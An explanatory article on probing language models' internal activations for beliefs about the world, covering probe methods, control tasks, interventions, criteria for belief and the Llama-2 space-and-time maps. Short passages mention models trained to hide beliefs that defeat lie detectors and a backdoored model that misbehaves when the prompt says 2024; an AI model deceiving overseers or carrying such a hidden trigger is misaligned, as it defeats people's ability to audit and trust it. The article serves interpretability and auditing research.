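# Probing language models to find out what they believe about the world

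## What a probe reads and what would count as a belief

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to predict something about the input, such as where a city lies, what year a text comes from, or whether a sentence is true. Researchers apply probes to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out what those models have learned about the world from text. Some also hope to detect when what a model says doesn't match its internal state.

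Suppose a chatbot says that the year is 2026. It may have copied the date from its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation. Most of its training text is older, and a few turns later it may work out somebody's age as if it were 2024. An auditor wants to know whether anything inside the model also represents the year as 2026. Asking again helps little, because the same process produces the second answer. So the auditor records the model's internal numbers and fits a probe to read the year from them, as researchers have done. Getting a reading this way is fairly easy, but working out what it means is harder.

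### From text to a list of numbers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, does further computation and adds the result to the list, which is called the residual stream. The state of the residual stream at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to each possible next token.

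Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a sentence is the first where the model can have processed the whole sentence. Many probes therefore read the activation at that token. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) drew a map of the world from the activations of Llama-2 models. One activation in these models holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the model's size.

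### Two probes, worked by hand

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the general form as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. For a numerical target, $g$ does nothing. For classes, it turns the sums into probabilities. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples, and the language model itself stays as it was.

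When the target is a number, such as a year or a latitude, the usual choice is ridge regression. Gurnee and Tegmark's version is

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

Each row of $A$ is the activation for one example, and $Y$ holds the true values. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred examples, a probe without the second term could fit almost any set of values.

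Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, and an auditor with four prompts whose dates are certain:

| Activation | True year | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 2017 | 2017.6 |
| (−1, 1) | 2019 | 2019.2 |
| (1, −1) | 2021 | 2020.8 |
| (1, 1) | 2023 | 2022.4 |

If we count years from 2020, the targets are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Then $A^\top A$ is 4 times the identity matrix and $A^\top Y$ is (8, 4). With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are (2, 1) and fit the four prompts exactly. With $\lambda = 1$, they shrink to (8/5, 4/5), or (1.6, 0.8), so the predictions in the table are slightly too close to 2020.

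The score that matters comes from held-out data, examples that the auditor kept out of the fitting. Say there are three, with activations (−1.5, 0.5), (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5). The probe predicts 2018, 2020 and 2022, and the true years are 2017, 2020 and 2023. Auditors summarise such results with R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2} = 1 - \frac{1 + 0 + 1}{9 + 0 + 9} \approx 0.89$$

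A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the mean year scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on held-out data.

When the target is a class, such as true or false, the standard tool is logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. With weights (2, −1) and $b = -0.5$, two true sentences whose activations are (1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3) get sums of 1.0 and 0.2, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.55. Two false sentences whose activations are (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.3) get sums of −1.0 and 0.4, which give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.60.

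The common summary of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The probe ranks three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false sentence correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the ranking is reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to every sum leaves it at 0.75, even though the probe now classifies all four sentences as true.

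These weights are meaningful only for the model and layer that produced them. The seventeenth number in one model's activation has no counterpart in another's. Even two stages in the training of a single model can arrange their information differently, so that a probe fitted at one stage performs worse at the other, as Barez and colleagues note. The same method can be used on a new model, but the auditor has to refit the weights and repeat the tests. In a lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the researchers fitted a separate probe for each of four models. Repeating the tests was harder because they wanted to try each probe on three further kinds of lie but had data for all three only for Llama.

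### Decoding, use and belief

The toy probe for the year supports only the claim that the year can be decoded from the activations. People often conclude from this that the model uses the year, or that it believes the year is 2023, but each of those claims needs its own evidence.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced probes, claimed only that they could decode information from a network's layers. The paper studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without disturbing it. It also found that, on a handwritten digit recognition task, the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy may therefore depend little on what the network has learned.

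It may also owe a lot to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model of the time, to identify parts of speech. They also trained them on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned those tags, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them itself. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated patterns, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The real task alone would not have distinguished the two probes, and the result is a good argument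 for keeping probes linear. For facts about places, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) built its control by shuffling the correct answers among the examples ten times. The method is still in use, for example in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which replaces accuracy with AUROC.

A control task doesn't test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) treats this as a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the model and the probe's score doesn't measure how the model does its own task. The review cites an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read the property.

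To test for use, a researcher has to interfere with the model. Ablation takes the probe's direction out of the activation and lets the model carry on:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For the true sentence at (1.0, 0.5) and weights (2, −1), the product $h \cdot w$ is 1.5 and $\|w\|^2$ is 5, so the researcher subtracts 0.3 times (2, −1) and gets (0.4, 0.8). Its weighted sum is 0, and the same procedure gives 0 for every other sentence. If the model now gets worse at telling true from false, the direction mattered. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Removal can also miss part of its target or damage something next to it. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust activations and made a model better at matching verbs to their subjects, while Elazar and colleagues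 (2021) found that removing an easily read property could have little effect on the model's performance.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps information between runs of a model, whereas ablation deletes it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Researchers run the model on two inputs, move part of the activation from one run into the other and count how often the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. That part may be spread over many neurons, so DAS learns a rotation of the activation space that gathers it in one place. The paper's smallest example is a network of two neurons that computes "P and Q". It rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8.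 Copying the first neuron's value from a run on (true, true) into a run on (false, true) should change the answer to "true", but the sum reaches only 1.54. Undoing the rotation before copying and redoing it afterwards raises the sum to 1.88. An auditor could similarly swap the year a chatbot assumes between a 2024 prompt and a 2026 prompt, and see whether the ages it computes change by two. DAS has to use a simple map, such as a rotation, because swaps can otherwise succeed even in untrained models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in models with random weights when the maps are non-linear and unrestricted.

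### Four conditions for a belief

Even if the probe for the year passes all of these tests, whether it has found a belief depends on what "belief" means. The most detailed proposal for language models comes from the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model then uses to produce its output. A candidate has to do well on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which comes in degrees.

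Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it does so well, and false beliefs would explain little. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, since nobody can label "humans have free will" as true or false. Accuracy alone is also not enough, because true statements on settled questions tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, and an accurate probe may be detecting any of these properties.

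Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the model rates "Paris is in France" as true, it should also rate a paraphrase as true and the negation as false. If the reading for the current year is 2026, "it is not 2026" should get a low rating. The probes tested in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* failed even on plain negation. Coherence also isn't enough to identify belief, because a probe that tracked "most Westerners believe it" would give roughly coherent readings too.

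Uniformity requires one decoding scheme for all subjects, whether cities, numbers or job candidates. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is for the investigator's benefit. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, and in a sense it would still have beliefs. But an auditor wants to apply the probe to questions whose answers nobody knows, and can do so only if a scheme fitted on known answers generalizes to those questions.

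The use condition requires that a model act on the representation. In their example, a model is asked what to carry in the rain and recommends an umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation as a belief. In general, this is the hardest condition to check, because what a system does with a belief depends on its goals. For example, true beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two produce opposite sentences.

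The four conditions leave out stability over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein discuss and set aside. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested something close to it in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* They argued with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 about five elementary facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They offered no counter-evidence, only appeals to friendship and general doubts about knowledge, and found lines of conversation that led models to give up these facts or suspend judgment on them. Some of the newer models held out longer. They take this as evidence against calling the tested facts core beliefs, which is a narrower conclusion than that the models have no beliefs. The study also examined only what the models wrote. A model that gives in to a pushy user might still represent the original fact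 in its activations, and a probe is the natural way to check.

### The objection that there is nothing to find

Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models. Shanahan wrote in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences, and that a simple question-answering system built on one has no beliefs, properly speaking. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together. On that view, a probe for the year has found a fact about text that mentions years.

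Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans ended up tracking the truth about many things because it helped. Predicting text about the world may likewise be easier for a system that keeps track of the world. The reply seems right, but it establishes only that models could have beliefs, so Herrmann and Levinstein call the matter a live hypothesis and ask for tests. Shanahan's position is also milder than the quotation suggests. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the reductionist reading and accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but objects to applying the word "belief" to it because it is completely passive until somebody builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that people credit animals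 with beliefs without supposing that those beliefs are just like human ones.

Belief can also be defined without looking inside the model. On what philosophers call an interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if assuming that it has them, and that it acts rationally on them, predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and forecasting social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers about each case to infer a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked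 the answers correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons, but they were much less accurate for weaker models.

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. That doubt now looks too strong for the best current models on yes-or-no questions like these. But an auditor still has reason to look inside the model, because a consistently deceptive model's behaviour would also be predictable from the belief it pretends to have. For an audit, it is enough to count as a belief a representation that the model uses and that is accurate, coherent and uniform enough to read.

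### Five questions for any probe

An auditor who receives a probe result can put five questions to it.

1. Does it work on held-out data? A probe with 8,192 weights can memorise a small set of examples. Trying every layer and reporting the best one is a form of fitting too, so the final score should come from examples that played no part in that choice either. Barez and colleagues also ask for results over several random seeds and several ways of splitting the data.

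2. Does it beat simpler sources? Control tasks and untrained networks supply two comparisons. A third is the text itself. If a search for four-digit numbers in the prompt finds the year as well as the probe does, the probe has shown very little about the model.

3. Does it survive new wording and new data? This is where many probes fail. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models that had instructions to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to hide a belief, after verifying the belief in the reasoning that each model writes out before answering. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply, and Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

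4. Does the model use what the probe reads? For some purposes the answer hardly matters. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a planted fault, which behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly when it gave 2024. A simple linear probe picked out the bad cases with an AUROC above 0.99, and an alarm needs no more than that. A claim about belief does need more, and only ablation, swapping or some other intervention can supply it.

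5. Could its labels stand for something else? An auditor who fits the year probe on prompts that state the date has labelled them "2026", but the same label fits "the latest year mentioned so far" and "the year the user wants to hear". Held-out prompts of the same kind share the ambiguity, so a high score on them can't resolve it. It takes examples in which the readings come apart, such as a conversation in 2026 about a novel set in 2031.

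## Places and dates read from Llama-2, and the same map in word statistics

In October 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark made the first large attempt to read facts about the world in this way, fitting probes to the activations for 186,669 names of places, people, artworks and news stories. Researchers disagreed about whether predicting text teaches a model only correlations between words or also a compact model of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark argued for a world model and tried to extract a literal map from the activations.

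### Six datasets and one kind of probe

Three of their datasets list places with their latitude and longitude, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three give the years historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines. The world places come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those whose articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, since a model is unlikely to have learned where an obscure village is. The New York list comes from the city government and includes many schools, churches and housing blocks that few outsiders have heard of.

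They ran each name through the model, saved the activation at its last token in every layer, and fitted ridge regression probes to these activations. They also removed some shortcuts the probes could have used. About a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so the probes would have read the activation at "Iowa". They changed these names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". They kept each artist's works together in either the training or the test data, and did the same with the buildings of each New York complex.

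These are the R² scores on held-out names, from a layer 60% of the way through each Llama-2 model:

| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
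| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Bigger models did better on every dataset. Six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A non-linear probe with 256 hidden neurons never scored more than 0.02 above the linear one and often scored below it, so they concluded that space and time lie along straight directions in the activations, or at least that a linear probe can read them.

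An R² of 0.9 looks like a map, but names give a lot away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much a predictor can learn from spelling alone. Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name, left the language model out altogether and trained on the same names as the original probes. That was enough for an R² of 0.61 on world places, 0.46 on US places and 0.60 on historical figures. The more informative number is then the share of the remaining distance to 1 that the probe covers:

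$$\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{spelling}}}$$

For Llama-2-70B on world places, this is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, so most of the world map remains after the test. The ratio is 58% for historical figures and 54% for headlines.

The New York map is not clearly more accurate than one predicted from the spelling of place names, which scores 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). The 7B model scores below that range and the 70B model scores within it. The names of New York places often contain boroughs and numbers, and reading those could account for the whole result. Gurnee and Tegmark had hoped that large enough models would form detailed maps of single cities, because the largest model had its greatest relative advantage on New York. A more recent paper, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (November 2026),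 gives that hope little support. It sorted the hidden states of GPT, Qwen and Gemma models for places in Los Angeles into clusters. In models without special training, the clusters were scattered over the city almost at random. Clustering is less sensitive than a probe, though, because it detects only the differences that dominate the activations.

### Prompts, random tokens and capitals

If a model represents where a place is, a probe's reading of its location shouldn't depend much on the words around the name. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this on Llama-2-70B with several prompts. Putting a question in front of the name, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", made almost no difference, and neither did a hint that the place was in the US or in New York. The model apparently represents the location whether or not the prompt asks for it, which makes sense because later text might depend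 on it.

Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers had expected. Writing the name in capitals lowered them less, probably because capitals break a name into unfamiliar tokens. For headlines, adding a full stop and reading the activation there improved the score, which suggests that the model summarizes the sentence at its end. The researchers call the representations fairly robust on this evidence. But the effect of the random tokens makes it harder to call the reading a belief, because those tokens carry no information about where a city is.

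### A map or a list of countries

A probe can also score high if the model's activations encode only which country each place is in. Suppose the only location information in an activation is three numbers. The first is 1 for places in Portugal and 0 for all others, and the second and third do the same for France and Poland. A longitude probe can weight each number by that country's average longitude, say −8, 2 and 19 degrees, and so predict the country's average for every place in it.

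| City | True longitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Porto | −9 | −8 |
| Faro | −8 | −8 |
| Brest | −4 | 2 |
| Strasbourg | 8 | 2 |
| Poznań | 17 | 19 |
| Lublin | 23 | 19 |

The squared errors add up to 93 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 921.5, so R² is about 0.90. But the probe predicts the same longitude for Brest, near the Atlantic, and Strasbourg, on the German border. All the geography is in the probe's weights, which came from the researcher's labels.

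A researcher can detect such a probe by leaving a whole country out of the fitting. Suppose the probe is fitted on equal numbers of cities from Portugal, France and Czechia (whose cities have an average longitude of 15 degrees) and then applied to Poland. The number for Poland was 0 in every training example, so its weight stays at 0. The probe therefore places every Polish city at 3 degrees, the average of the training cities, and would place Japanese cities there too.

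Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test, which they call block holdout, with countries, US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. They scored it by proximity error, which for one place is the share of all places whose predictions fall closer to its true location than its own prediction does. If 71 of 1,000 predictions fall closer to Paris than the prediction for Paris does, the error is 0.071. Guessing gives 0.5. This measure treats a 500 km miss as a bigger mistake on the US East Coast than in Siberia. They ran a similar test with kinds of entity, for example fitting without any books and testing on books. The table gives the errors for Llama-2-70B. The two ordinary-split columns differ partly because the second test leaves out the most common kind of entity in some datasets.

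| Dataset | Block | Ordinary split | Block held out | Ordinary split | Kind held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
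| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving a block of dates out of the probe's training data barely increases the error, perhaps because most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides. Leaving out a country more than doubles the error, though it stays far below the error from guessing, while leaving out a New York borough brings it close to that level. The probe also mostly works on kinds of entity left out of training, which is evidence against it adding together separate latitude directions for cities and lakes. The main exception is entertainment, where the predictions were still in a good order but the dates were off, because songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades.

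In plots, the probe tends to place held-out countries in the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark think the model has its own coordinates, and the probe memorises how to convert those coordinates into degrees for the countries it was fitted on. The conversion would then fail for a new country, even though the direction carries over.

A list of memberships can produce the same pattern if it includes larger groups. Suppose the toy activation has a fourth number, which is 1 wherever most people speak a Slavic language. In the training data, only Czech cities have it. Ridge regression penalizes one large weight more than two small ones, so it divides the eastward shift for Czech cities equally between "Czechia" and "Slavic". Polish cities share the "Slavic" number, so with a very small penalty they now land at about 8 degrees. That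 is correctly east of the training average, but 11 degrees too far west. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could explain their result, and they call it weak evidence.

They also fitted probes to the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. This cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which left the probes much less capacity to memorise. The probes needed far fewer components to get the order of places and dates right than to get the values right. This could be because the model has its own coordinates and the probe needs many weights to convert them, but a few broad regional features could also produce this result.

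### Edits to neurons and activations

None of these tests shows that the model uses what the probe reads. To look for evidence that it does, Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found neurons whose activity tracks the location or date of a named entity, across all the kinds of entity in a dataset. No one had trained these neurons on coordinates, although the search relied on a probe that was trained on them.

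One such neuron, in layer 19 of the 7B model, correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of fixed values and watched the predicted decade change for a famous song, a film and a book. They compared it with nine other neurons from the same layer. They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, while running the model on Wikipedia text. Without one space neuron, the model got worse at predicting codes for climate types and temperatures. Without another, it got worse at predicting "Europe" in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". They report only the ten worst-hit contexts for each neuron, so the experiment shows where each neuron affects predictions but doesn't measure how much the model's geography depends on it.

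Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the location encoded in a model's activations. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and cities from 100 countries. They used a probe's gradient to find the direction in which to change an activation so that the predicted coordinates would move towards a chosen point. They changed the activation in small steps, put it back into the model and ran the later layers. They also fitted some probes to distances over the globe, because a probe fitted to degrees treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart, although they are the same line. Non-linear probes clearly beat linear ones in these models, unlike in Llama-2.

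Their first test used a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved the model's activations towards the city's true location and fell when they moved them away, while random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, though not enough to change the answer.

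The second test measured which word GPT-Neo predicted after a city's name and "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about one city in 550, while eighty steps away from it reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could add little. But steps away from a target have no natural end, so they can carry an activation far outside the range the model ever produces, where it may fail whatever the direction represents. The paper includes a random-noise comparison for the classifier but not for the next word. An edit towards the true coordinates is also an edit towards the right country, so the test can't show whether the model uses a map or a list of countries. The Tokyo edit is better evidence because it predicted which answers would rise,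 but it shows only that the model uses location at the scale of continents.

### The same probes on word vectors

Ruder (2023), in *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, found the map unsurprising. Word vectors from word2vec, a much older and simpler method, could already be added and subtracted to get results such as Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome, and other researchers had read coordinates from small models. Ruder asked for comparisons with earlier models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* had made one in 2021, though it covered only a few hundred cities. It found that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 placed cities no better than word2vec.

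In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) made the comparison on the original data for world places and historical figures. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers, here 300, that an algorithm computes for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name to represent it, and kept the original split and the ridge regression. Three standard sets of vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on places and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 for the Llama-2 models.

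Taken alone, this is a mild challenge, because Garg's letter counts did at least as well with more flexible predictors, and the gap to Llama-2 is wide. Piecing together names of several tokens doesn't explain the whole gap. When Barenholtz averaged the models' own input vectors over all tokens of a name, he got 0.52 to 0.60, so the layers between the input and the probe contribute the rest.

The second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, is stronger. It assigns a static vector to each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to that article and on the articles it is linked with, so Washington the state and Washington the president have different vectors. The table compares the methods on held-out names that have such a vector. The figures for order within countries are correlations between predicted and true coordinates after subtracting each country's average. Where two figures are given,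 they are for latitude and longitude.

| Source of the numbers | Places: R² | Places: order within countries | Places: median error | Figures: R² | Figures: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
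| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Measured by R², entity vectors, which are produced without running a language model, match Pythia on places and beat it on dates, where they are also statistically tied with Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz points out that the vectors have two advantages in this comparison. Each vector is already linked to a specific entity, whereas a language model has to work out which entity a name refers to, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. R² also overstates how well the vectors do on places, where their typical error is twice Pythia's.

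Barenholtz then finds that most of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its country gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the models. Replacing each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with its average prediction for that country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 and 0.94. So within countries, the probe's errors lowered R² more than its weak ordering of places raised it. No method usefully ordered people within their century.

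Holding out whole continents is a harder test than holding out one country, and every method scored an R² below 0, which is worse than guessing the average. For places in the Americas, the median error in the longitude read from Llama-2-7B was 152 degrees. With a span of death years held out, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the word vectors and entity vectors scored below 0. The language models seem to contain some information about dates that the vectors lack.

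One of Barenholtz's analyses supports Gurnee and Tegmark more than the paper's title suggests. Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country. R² fell to about 0, as expected, but a new probe on the remainder scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within countries, well above the original probe. When Barenholtz also subtracted what averaged word vectors could predict, these scores fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore holds some information about where a place lies within its country, and much of it can't be linearly predicted from averaged word vectors. Barenholtz did not test how much the entity vectors would account for, or how the 70B model would do.

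### From co-occurrence to a circle, a line and a map

Word vectors can contain coordinates because place names resemble other words that are associated with a region. Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names further east or west. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western ones are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these words carry a good deal of information about longitude, even though none of them refers to it.

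Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical account. It starts from how often words appear near one another. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. Algorithms like word2vec work, to a good approximation, from the matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

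An entry in the matrix is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The algorithm finds the matrix's leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns. Each word's vector records how much of each pattern the word has.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that for words that name points on a continuum, such as months, years or places, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the points. January, for example, is associated with March as strongly as June is with August. They call this translation symmetry. It fits Wikipedia well for months and years, where the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

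Symmetry of this kind forces the patterns to be waves. Take four words for the seasons, with an association of 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, but it is the same for every word and disappears when we subtract the mean. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 0.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.3. Using the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons form a circle in the right order, though the matrix contains only association strengths. With twelve months, the two patterns become a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year.

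Historical years have a beginning and an end, so the waves no longer have to close up. For an exponential fall-off, the strength of the $n$-th wave is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

where $k_n$ is the wave's frequency and $\sigma$ is the distance over which words remain associated. Slow waves are therefore the strongest. The first few arrange the years along an open curve, and the faster ones add the ripples that other researchers had seen in language models.

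A linear probe can predict a date from the vectors because its prediction is a weighted sum of these wave patterns, and such a sum can approximate a straight line as closely as we like, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove, for an evenly spaced and periodic case, that the best probe's squared error with $r$ components shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is 1 for time and 2 for places. Halving this error takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. They use this result to explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could read coordinates from a modest number of principal components.

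Real places aren't evenly spaced, so for the 48 contiguous US states they computed the patterns numerically from a matrix that depended only on distance. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, for instance from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appear in Wikipedia word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Departures from symmetry also affect the shape. For example, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover.

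When Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They explain that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" more often with "August", so each month's place in the year can be recovered from the words around it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

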